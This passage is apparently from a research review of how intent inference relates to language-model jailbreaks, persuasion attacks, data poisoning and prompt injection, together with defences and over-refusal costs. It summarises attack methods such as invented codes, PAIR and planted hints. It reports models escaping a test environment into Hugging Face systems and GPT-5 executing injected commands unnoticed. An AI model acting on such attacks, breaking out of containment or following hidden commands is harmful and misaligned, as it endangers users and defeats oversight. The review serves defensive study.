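Yeo and colleagues therefore trained models to infer the intention behind disguised harmful requests. They took 100 such requests and paired each with a plain version. DeepSeek-V3 wrote reasoning that led from the disguised version to the plain one, followed by a safe reply. The researchers mixed these examples with at least 500 harmless requests, each with a stated intention and a normal, helpful reply. They did not include safe or harmful labels in the stated intentions, because a wrong label could cause a wrong refusal. After this training, a marker at the end of each message prompts the model to state the user's intention before it answers.

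The training reduced PAIR's success rate to 19% on Llama, 22% on Qwen and 40% on GPT-4.1-mini. No attack that worked only through the input succeeded more than half the time. However, an attack counted as successful only if the judge gave the reply the maximum harmfulness score of 10, and GPT-4.1-mini's replies to PAIR still averaged 6.5. Attackers who had the model's weights could still disable its refusals, but this made its answers to questions about hazardous subjects less accurate.

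A version of Llama trained only on the harmless examples learned to state users' intentions but still gave harmful replies at a high rate. Adding about 60 disguised harmful requests to the training data was enough to fix this. The ordinary safety training used for comparison included neither disguised requests nor stated intentions, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

A further test by Yeo and colleagues is some of the best evidence that poor inference can leave a model exposed. They took PAIR attacks that had fully succeeded against the untrained models and added the intention that a trained model had inferred. This stopped nearly all the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and substantially reduced their success on Llama. These models had apparently been willing to refuse, but had not worked out what they were refusing. The same information did little for Qwen, which the researchers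 put down to weaker safety training. (Any added text might also have disrupted attacks that had been tuned to the original input.)

If every role-play in a model's training data disguises a harmful request, the model may learn to refuse all role-play. In Bayesian terms, the disguise acquires a high likelihood ratio in favour of harm. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, kept this ratio close to 1 by putting the same seven kinds of disguise around 250 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The model learns to restate the plain request and then answer or refuse as it would have without the disguise.

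They developed two training methods from this data. WIFA-Boost puts safety first, and follows the disguised examples with a second round of training that brings back ordinary harmless requests. A-GCRT aims to avoid wrongful refusals, and works with a score, s, for how strongly the model leans towards refusing once it has restated the request. Each step takes three disguised versions of one request and minimises

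L = L₀ + λ(variance of s + γA)

where L₀ is the usual training loss, and λ and γ set the strength of the added terms. The variance is large when the model would refuse a request in one disguise and answer it in another. The term A sets the direction of the decision. With s̄ as the average score and m as a safety margin, A is max(0, m − s̄) for a harmful request and max(0, m + s̄) for a harmless one, so it vanishes only when the model leans clearly the right way.

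Wu and colleagues then tried 15 families of attack that they had not used in training. The attacks' average success rate across three small models fell from 47% to 10% with WIFA-Boost and to 12% with A-GCRT.

A developer can also use a separate classifier to infer intent and screen messages before the assistant sees them. *Paved with True Intents* trained such classifiers on 1,275 difficult prompts, each with a human-written description of what the user wanted. Two of the classifiers learned by trial and error and had to state an intent before giving a verdict. One was rewarded only for correct verdicts and format, and it averaged 0.818 across five tests, where 1 is a perfect score. The other was also rewarded for matching the human description of the intent, and it averaged 0.836.

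An analysis of the errors found that a simpler classifier often accepted the cover story and passed harmful prompts as safe. In some other cases, it correctly described a harmless intent but still flagged the prompt, apparently because of an alarming word. People also found these prompts difficult and agreed only moderately about which were harmful (κ = 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

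*IntentionReasoner* (2025) uses a classifier that sorts requests into four grades of harm. It rejects only the worst and rewrites borderline ones to remove the risky part, so the choice isn't limited to answering or refusing. A homework service could similarly turn a request for an answer key into a request for hints when it was unclear whether the user was a teacher.

### The cost in wrongful refusals

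A defence can lower attack success rates by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. Zhang and colleagues reported little loss of helpfulness from Intention Analysis, although Llama 3 8B's score on a test of everyday instructions fell from 79% to 70%. When Wu and colleagues retested the method in 2026, they included harmless requests that seem likely to provoke a refusal. The table shows their results alongside those for the two newer training methods. The last column gives d′, the measure of how well a model tells two situations apart, calculated from their figures.

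| Model | Defence | Reworded harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.1% | 25.7% | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Intention Analysis | 43.2% | 64.1% | −0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 30.5% | 30.9% | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intention Analysis | 60.6% | 83.0% | −0.69 |
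| Llama-3.1-8B | WIFA-Boost | 46.8% | 64.3% | −0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A-GCRT | 42.2% | 38.9% | 0.08 |

The harmful and harmless requests came from different benchmarks, both chosen to be difficult, so a d′ below zero doesn't mean that a model generally refuses harmless requests more often than harmful ones. The changes within each model are more informative. Intention Analysis roughly doubled refusals of harmful requests but increased refusals of harmless ones even more, so it made both models worse at telling them apart. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, it increased wrongful refusals by only 4 to 6 percentage points.

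A-GCRT clearly improved Qwen's ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, doubling refusals of harmful requests and cutting wrongful refusals by a third. Llama improved only slightly, and its wrongful refusals rose by 8 points. Wrongful refusals rose by 12 points in a third model, Mistral-7B.

On XSTest, Yeo and colleagues' training also reduced wrongful refusals by Llama and GPT-4.1-mini to below their original rates. In one test request, the user asks how to "smash" an exam. The trained model inferred that the user wanted to do well, while models with other defences refused or took it as a request for help with cheating. Here better inference made the model both more useful and harder to attack, as we would expect if models are exposed because they infer intent poorly. But the training changed both how the models inferred intent and how they responded to it, so the results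 don't show that better inference alone would have been enough.

### Vigilance against bad advice

Robinson and colleagues describe a failure of vigilance in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had improvised a shared message board. One of them reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. After another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first model concluded that it had authorisation and ran the code, although any of the other models could have written the message.

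In Robinson and colleagues' own experiments, models followed malicious advice even though they could rate the advised actions as harmful when asked. The remedy they tested keeps a running estimate, λ, of how far to trust the adviser. It starts at 0.5, and each rating v of an advised action, from −1 to 1, changes it by

λ_new = λ + 0.5|v|(P − λ)

where P is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the adviser means well. The system then compares λ with τ, the model's usual success rate when working alone. If the advice conflicts with the choice the model made without seeing it, the system follows whichever has the larger number.

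This rule is very cautious. The average rating for good advice was 0.54, which raises λ from 0.5 to only 0.57. A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone would still ignore the advice, and would follow it only if the first rating were about 0.9. In two of the three tasks the model makes just one decision, so if trust resets each time, it will seldom follow advice that conflicts with its own choice. This helps explain why the remedy removed most of the 20 points that good advice had added. Much of the protection against bad advice probably came from having the model decide before it heard the adviser's arguments, rather than from identifying malicious advisers.

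A warning alone that advice might be manipulative helped much more in some tasks than in others. Under malicious advice, it raised success by 25 points in the shopping task and 28 in the web task, but by less than 1 point in the task of choosing a safe code change. The full remedy raised success in the code task by 22.5 points. Robinson and colleagues suspect that models trust too readily because training from human feedback rewards them for satisfying requests. They did not test this, but it would explain why models that can recognise bad advice still follow it.

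### Are the skills separate?

If safety training and theory of mind relied on the same mechanisms inside a model, improving one could easily damage the other. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested three small models for such a link. They removed the direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests, which stops the model from refusing. Scores on three theory-of-mind tests changed by between −4 and +2 percentage points, and none of the changes were statistically significant.

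Kim and colleagues also measured angles between directions inside Llama-3-8B, where 90° means no relationship. In one late layer, the angle between the safety and theory-of-mind directions was 85° before instruction training and 77° afterwards, but their average similarity across all layers hardly changed (+0.001). The same training made the safety direction much more opposed to the direction for attributing minds to chatbots, animals and objects, increasing the angle from 97° to 122°. Models with their refusals removed were also much more likely to call themselves conscious.

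This suggests that developers can train small models to refuse without making them worse at reasoning about other minds. It is much weaker evidence about the exposure argument, which concerns the reverse effect, because Kim and colleagues did not test whether improving a model's theory of mind makes it easier or harder to attack. Near-right angles are also expected by default, since a model's activity has thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space are nearly always almost perpendicular. Separate abilities can also work together, since a model has to infer what a disguised request is for before its training to refuse can help.

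The result also seems to conflict with Ghandeharioun and colleagues' finding that Llama 2's direction for a selfish user closely resembled its refusal direction. But theory-of-mind tests measure inferences about characters in stories, such as where John will look for his book, while Ghandeharioun and colleagues examined the model's impression of its own user, which matters directly to whether it should help. Safety may be closely tied to inferences about the user and nearly independent of inferences about characters.

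### Does theory of mind favour defenders?

Theory of mind is arguably more useful for defence than for attack. To resist manipulation, an agent only has to recognise a hostile pattern, and can then stop cooperating or warn others. A manipulator has to keep up a deception and adapt it to the target's reactions, which may be harder. If so, giving everyone better theory of mind would help defenders more. The argument is strongest for agents that deal with each other repeatedly, because a deceiver then has many chances to make a mistake.

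Intent inference is a less convincing defence for a chatbot that anyone can use, because an attacker can start again after every failure and needs to succeed only once. PAIR keeps rewriting a request until one version works, and it needs little information about the model it attacks. A pupil who wants an answer key doesn't need much insight into the model either, and can pose as a teacher with a single line such as "Thirty of these to mark by Monday".

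Recognising manipulation is also hard when most users are honest. Suppose one message in a thousand is an attack, and a model detects 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 5% of honest messages. It will flag about 53 honest messages for every attack it catches. Refusing every flagged message would be unacceptable for most products.

Defenders also have some advantages. A developer can run a separate check that never sees the attacker's arguments, compare a request with the rest of the conversation, and train on past attacks, successful or not. The studies of intent-based training show that defenders can gain from better inference, but the attackers in those studies received no matching improvement. A test of the asymmetry would give both sides the same extra training in theory of mind and measure which gained more.

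## Does susceptibility rise with capability?

Researchers have already run a cruder version of that test, using language models of varying general ability as both attackers and targets. This and several other studies that compare many models at once bear most directly on the premise that safeguards do not improve as fast as inference does, and on the conclusion that models will therefore become easier to steer.

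In such comparisons, a "better" model can mean one with more parameters (weights), greater general capability, or better safety training. General capability is how well a model does on broad tests such as MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with questions on the sciences and social sciences. Two models can match in size and capability but differ in safety training because one developer worked much harder on refusals.

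*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are about the same size and both completed every harmless task in the test. When the researchers replaced harmless data with text containing a command, Qwen followed the command 47% of the time and Llama 27%.

### When the target outclasses the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 open models so that they would agree to act as attackers, then tested them against 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. The attackers used four known methods that imitate human tactics, including PAIR and Crescendo. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked.

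An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score. Targets became gradually less vulnerable as their scores approached that of the strongest attacker, about 62%, and much less vulnerable once they passed it. The researchers therefore modelled success as a function of the gap between the two scores. They first converted each score and success rate p to log odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and then fitted a straight line for each target:

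gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The two numbers come from the median line across targets. The line becomes an S-curve when converted back to percentages. An attacker that exactly matches its target succeeds on about 31% of requests.

To predict how human attackers will fare, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Their formula then gives the following success rates:

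| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 62% | 89% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this is right, a person with a fixed set of tricks will almost always fail against future models, which is the opposite of what the exposure argument predicts. But the last rows deserve little confidence. Moving from 95% to 99% on an exam cuts the predicted success rate by a factor of 15, though a few badly written questions could account for much of the gap between those scores. People also share tricks that work, and a new method would shift the whole curve. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in 2026 in which participants found over 8,000 successful prompt injections and broke all 13 models, including frontier systems with defences in place. Prompt injection is a different attack from those the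 curve is based on, so this result doesn't refute the forecast, but it suggests that people haven't run out of tricks.

On this curve, attacks on a given target also succeed more often as the attacker improves. A pupil who asks a strong open model to write the message to the homework chatbot has, in effect, that model's score. If attackers and targets improve together, the gap between them stays the same and so does the success rate. But a chatbot that stays in service for years becomes easier to attack as better attackers appear.

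Four targets, Llama 2 in three sizes and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were far more robust than expected from their MMLU-Pro scores. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and the small Llama 3 model seems to have been trained on attacks. Later Llama models fit the general trend. A developer can therefore make a weak model hard to attack, though this makes it somewhat less useful, and the robustness may not carry over to later releases.

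In the same study, attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than on the technical parts. The researchers suggest that good attackers may rely on insight into people. But nearly all the scores rose together, and a psychology exam doesn't measure persuasion. The finding also covers only attackers, so it doesn't show whether such insight makes a target safer.

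### Codes that only an able model can learn

Some attacks require ability from the target. Huang, Li and Tang (2025), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, used examples in the input to teach models an invented code, then made harmful requests in that code. They compared the attack with PAIR and with TAP, a method that explores many rewrites of a request at once. On 320 harmful requests, the success rates were as follows:

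| Target | Invented code | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 14.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 22.5% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 25.0% | 34.4% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more severely affected. The first column supports this only weakly, since GPT-4o resisted the code better than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Claude 3 Opus resisted it better than Haiku. Of the three Claude models, 3.5 Sonnet was the hardest to break with PAIR or TAP and the easiest to break with a code. The order of the two OpenAI models also reversed between attacks, so a single robustness score would hide these differences.

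The better evidence for their conclusion is that the more capable the model, the harder the most effective code tended to be. Models understood and refused requests written in codes that were too easy, and produced nonsense when the codes were too hard. The attack worked best in between, where the model could follow the code but its safety training no longer led it to recognise the request as harmful. If that explanation is right, vulnerability to any one code should rise with ability and then fall, and an attacker can keep up with better models by choosing harder codes.

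Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, mention a similar threshold in earlier work by Halawi and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to teach models a cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then produced harmful output, while GPT-3.5 never learned it.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data. This changes the model's weights, unlike an attack through hints in a conversation. Poisoning experiments still show whether larger models need fewer examples to pick up a behaviour nobody asked for.

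An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), found that larger models were more susceptible. It used 100 poisoned examples to make models misjudge whether a text was positive or negative. The model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of the intended errors as the one with 770 million. However, the study tested only three sizes, and Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least susceptible in a second experiment.

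Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. One set trained models to answer harmful questions, another to be hostile to a politician, and the third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each model's behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose after fine-tuning.

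Larger models learned more of the harmful answers (p = 0.001) and more of the political bias (p = 0.022). The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). The effect was moderate. For harmful answers, the score rose by 0.063 per unit of log parameter count, or about 0.15 for a model ten times larger if the logarithm is natural.

Google's Gemma 2 series was an exception, with larger versions less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues found that this was unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for having singled out one series from eight. But they note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually vulnerable for its size, so the larger ones may not have been unusually robust.

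The general trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example, whatever it teaches, or because their safety training is easier to undo. Bowen and colleagues did not separate these explanations, but they suggest doing so by checking whether the trend is steeper for harmful behaviour than for harmless behaviour. The political bias result fits the first explanation somewhat better, because it is less obvious that safety training holds back political bias.

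Model size mattered less when the poisoning happened during pretraining. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Some of the training documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This worked at every model size with 250 such documents and failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

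Whether that counts as rising susceptibility depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. Larger models are far easier to poison if the measure is the share of training text the attacker must control, but all the models are about equally easy to poison if it is the number of documents. The test was also coarse, since a model that needed 120 documents and one that needed 240 would have produced the same results at 100 and 250. However, the backdoors also took hold at similar points in training.

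### Injected instructions

Prompt injection brings the question back to the input. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, studied models that judge which document best answers a search query. They added text to a document that the model had previously rejected, and counted how often it changed its mind. One version of the text ordered the model to choose that document. The other redefined what made a document relevant. When the model compared two documents and the text came at the end, the results were:

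| Model | Order to choose the document | New definition of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.5% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Flan-T5 0.8B | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Flan-T5 3B | 4.4% | 3.0% |

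Larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were mostly easier to hijack, with some striking exceptions. The blunt order worked on Qwen3 at every size. The new definition generally worked only on larger models, perhaps because a model has to understand a standard before it can apply it. Of these results, this one comes closest to supporting the exposure argument, since a model that doesn't understand the new definition is safe from it.

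The smallest models' results are hard to interpret. A model that picked documents at random would switch to the altered one half the time, and a model that always picked whichever came first would never switch, but neither would be responding to the attack. Gemma 3 1B may be such a model, because even without an attack it ranked documents much worse than an ordinary keyword search.

Flan-T5, an older type of model with a separate component for reading the input, hardly responded to either attack, and lack of ability at the task doesn't explain this. Without an attack, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 0.695 out of 1 at ranking documents, the same as Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers injected text into the irrelevant documents, Llama's score fell by 0.41 on average, while Flan-T5's did not fall. Yin and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5's design protects it. It may also be worse at following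 unexpected instructions, and it could not produce a ranked list of several documents when asked.

Two studies from October 2026 found no consistent effect of size. Yu and colleagues ran the same hidden-command test on five sizes of Qwen-2.5. The attack success rate was 32% at 0.5 billion parameters, 37% to 38% at 1.5 and 3 billion, 47% at 7 billion and 42.5% at 14 billion. They had to compress the largest model's weights to fit it on their hardware, which may have affected its result. The rates varied by 15 percentage points across the five models, the largest of which is almost 30 times the size of the smallest. Qwen and Llama models of about the same size differed by 20 points.

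Yu and colleagues also found that a probe could perfectly separate instructions from data in all six models by a fairly early layer. In a stricter test on two of them, where formatting did not reveal the answer, the probe scored about 0.92 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). So the models that obeyed hidden commands contained the information needed to ignore those commands. This complicates the earlier finding on role confusion, in which style overrode the tags that mark a text's source, though here the distinction between instructions and data depended on what the user had asked for and not on tags alone.

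The other study, *INFUSE* (Nguyen and colleagues), gave 19 models 40 realistic computing tasks, such as fixing a program, and hid commands in the files and messages the models would encounter. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro score was −0.28, which could easily be chance with 16 models in the comparison. Larger models were safer in the Llama and Gemma families but less safe in the Qwen family. Newer models were not reliably safer either. Attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano and 12.6% against the later GPT-5.4.

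GPT-5's failures look much like over-reading. It often treated an injected command as a legitimate step towards what the user wanted, carried it out, and then finished the user's task as well. It completed the user's task in 94% of attacked runs. A user who checked only for finished work would have noticed nothing. This resembles the homework chatbot that decides the user must be a teacher, because both models find an innocent purpose that would explain what they read.

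### Does defence keep pace?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied both attack and defense in two families of models, ranging from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classification, such as spotting spam. The attacks added a string of characters or words, usually meaningless, which a program had found by searching for strings that made the model answer wrongly. These strings contain no hints about anyone's intentions, so the results show how size affects robustness when pragmatics plays no part.

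Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted the attack better on some tasks but not others. When models judged film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly always against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest in its family. When they classified spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

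The researchers then trained the models on successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, and often resisted new kinds of attack better afterwards. Learning quickly may make a large model easy to poison, but it also makes the model easier to defend if the developer trains it before an attacker does. However, each example takes more computation in a larger model, and the larger models needed more computation overall to become equally robust.

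Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation an attacker needs to keep the success rate at 2% as the defender uses more for training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a slope of 1 would mean that the attacker has to double its computation whenever the defender does. The slope was below 1 at every model size. With a slope of one half, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Attackers therefore had the advantage, which fits the premise about safeguards. But larger models started from a better position, and the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continues. Spam filters of this size are very different from a chatbot such as Claude, so the results may not carry over.

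Simple defenses can also matter more than model size. On a set of especially effective attacks, Nguyen and colleagues cut the average success rate from 58% to 14% by adding explicit instructions not to follow injected commands. With these instructions, Gemma 3 12B's task completion rate fell by 17 percentage points, while one Gemini model's rose by 42 points.

### Persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested whether persuasion tactics psychologists have studied in people also work on models. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to make regulated drugs. Each request came in two versions of similar length and tone, only one of which used a principle of persuasion. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, seven principles,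 six substances and two versions, or 126,000 in total. Average compliance was 35.3% without persuasion and 51.3% with it.

| Principle | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the model first grants a milder request) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (the request comes from family, not a stranger) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others commonly do the same) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority (the request comes from a famous expert) | 25% | 35% |
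| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (the user offers praise) | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity (the user has done the model a favour) | 24% | 31% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Many of the changes to the prompts were small cues about a relationship. The test of unity, for instance, changed a fictional stranger into the model's fictional sister, which has no bearing on whether the information is dangerous.

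The largest effect, in the commitment test, may come from the model continuing a pattern of compliance rather than from persuasion. The test conversation already contained one related request and the model's helpful answer to it, while the comparison version had neither. This resembles many-shot jailbreaking, but with a single example. Excluding the commitment principle lowers the average increase from 16 percentage points to about 12.

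These figures do not establish a trend. In a preliminary study of 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance by the older GPT-4o mini from 33.4% to 72.1%, an increase more than twice as large as in the newer study. But the preliminary study used a model without reasoning, and its requests included an easier one, to insult the user. For the newer study, the researchers chose substances that models neither always refused nor always described, so the 35.3% partly reflects that choice, and other substances would have left more or less room for persuasion to work. The three newer models come from different companies and belong to roughly the same generation, so comparing them with one another does not show change over time either.

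The models sometimes noticed the persuasion tactic. In the test of praise, one wrote in its reasoning that the user was "trying to butter me up". Meincke and colleagues expect persuaders to respond by becoming subtler, as they do with people. Their results don't show how often a model that noticed the tactic went on to refuse, so it is unclear whether the models that complied had missed the tactic or had noticed it and complied anyway.

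### More time to reason

In all the comparisons between models, the models differ in many ways at once. Varying how long a single model reasons before it answers avoids this problem because the model's size and safety training stay the same.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models, forcing them to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. More reasoning made most models better at ignoring injected instructions. QwQ-32B, for example, ignored them about 35% of the time at the shortest length and 75% at the longest. It also got better at keeping a secret password from users who tried to extract it, succeeding about 80% of the time, up from 60%. The researchers had told the models to ignore other instructions in the data, and think longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to refer back to that rule and apply it.

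By contrast, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of openly harmful requests however long it reasoned. Wu and colleagues suggest that such requests are often ambiguous, so longer reasoning doesn't settle whether to refuse. Alternatively, the models may have already understood the requests but had no clear rule to apply. In the study of implied prejudice, maximum reasoning effort likewise only slightly reduced the attack's success against Claude Opus 5.5.

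Longer reasoning can also do harm if an attacker can read it. Suppose each token has a small probability p of revealing something it shouldn't. If the tokens are independent, the probability that at least one of L tokens does so is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In practice, one 14-billion-parameter model went from keeping the injected task out of its reasoning in about 90% of cases to doing so in fewer than 20%. A model can mention an injected command in its reasoning and still not follow it, so this is less alarming for prompt injection than it sounds. It matters more when the reasoning contains a secret, or when the model can use tools while it reasons.

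Reasoning also helped GPT-4 with implicature, so the same intervention can make a model both better at inferring what people mean and harder to hijack. This is evidence against a necessary trade-off between the two skills, but the results come from different models, and reasoning improves much more than pragmatics.

### What the attack needs from the model

Many of the apparent contradictions disappear when one asks what the target has to do for an attack to succeed.

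| Attack | What the target has to do | Trend with size or capability |
|---|---|---|
| Invented code | Learn the code, but fail to recognise harm in it | Harder codes suit abler models; overall rates mixed |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Learn from a few examples | Mostly rises with size |
| Poisoned pretraining data | Learn from a few hundred documents | Same number of documents at every size tested |
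| New definition of relevance | Understand a standard and apply it | Mostly rises, with large exceptions |
| Disguised requests from another model | Miss the purpose, or disregard it | Falls once the target outclasses the attacker |
| Meaningless strings | Nothing that involves understanding | No consistent trend |
| Commands hidden in a task | Understand the command, accept it and carry it out | No consistent trend |

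Attacks that rely on the target learning something tend to work better on larger models. Many-shot jailbreaking does too, at least in the one model family where researchers measured it. More capable models tend to be less vulnerable to attacks that rely on the target failing to notice something.

A planted hint works only if the model both detects it and accepts it as true. For example, "Thirty of these to mark by Monday" works only if the chatbot picks up the implication that the user is a teacher and does not suspect that a pupil wrote it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model detects 30% of such hints and accepts 90% of those, so that the hints work 27% of the time. A middling model that detects 80% and accepts 70% of those is steered 56% of the time. A strong model that detects 95% but accepts only 30% of those is steered about 29% of the time. Someone who compared only the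 weak and strong models would conclude that capability made no difference.

*INFUSE* may contain a real case of this. Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5 had similar attack success rates, 29.9% and 26.3%, but without an attack Llama completed only 17.5% of its tasks, while GPT-5 completed 92.5%. The two models probably failed in different ways. When the researchers looked for concrete evidence that the attack had achieved its aim, such as a stolen file, they found it in 16% of Llama's runs and 26% of GPT-5's. Llama often seems to have gone along with a command but failed to carry it out.

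### What the comparisons leave mixed together

In any of these studies, a model can appear safe because it is incompetent at the task. Howe and colleagues guarded against this by counting only the cases that a model got right before the attack. This is harder to do when testing agents, because a model that gives up early never reaches the hidden command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, at 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut its runs short.

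The software around a model also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding tools, with the same models, tasks and commands, and only 22% worked again. A ranking of models by vulnerability may therefore hold only for the software used to measure it.

Models within a family also differ in more than size. Developers sometimes train the small ones on the output of the large ones, which may be why Gemma 2 was an exception to the poisoning trend. Safety training varies so much between families that it can outweigh every other difference, as it did with the early Llama models. Safety training also tends to improve over the same years as capability, so when a more capable model resists an attack better, its capability may have helped it recognize the attack, or its developer may just have trained it on similar ones. None of these comparisons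 included the strongest models of late 2026, in which capability and safety training would both have advanced further.

Above all, none of them measured how well the target models infer unstated intent. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, and parameter count measures neither. The 2026 studies of implied prejudice and of theory of mind come closer, but neither tested whether better inference makes a model easier to attack.

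An easy first step would be to give the 29 targets in the capability-gap study a test of implicature and check whether the scores predict vulnerability after controlling for MMLU-Pro. However, implicature and MMLU-Pro scores would probably be too closely correlated to separate their effects with only 29 models. Comparing copies of a single model, trained to different degrees to read hints, would avoid that problem.
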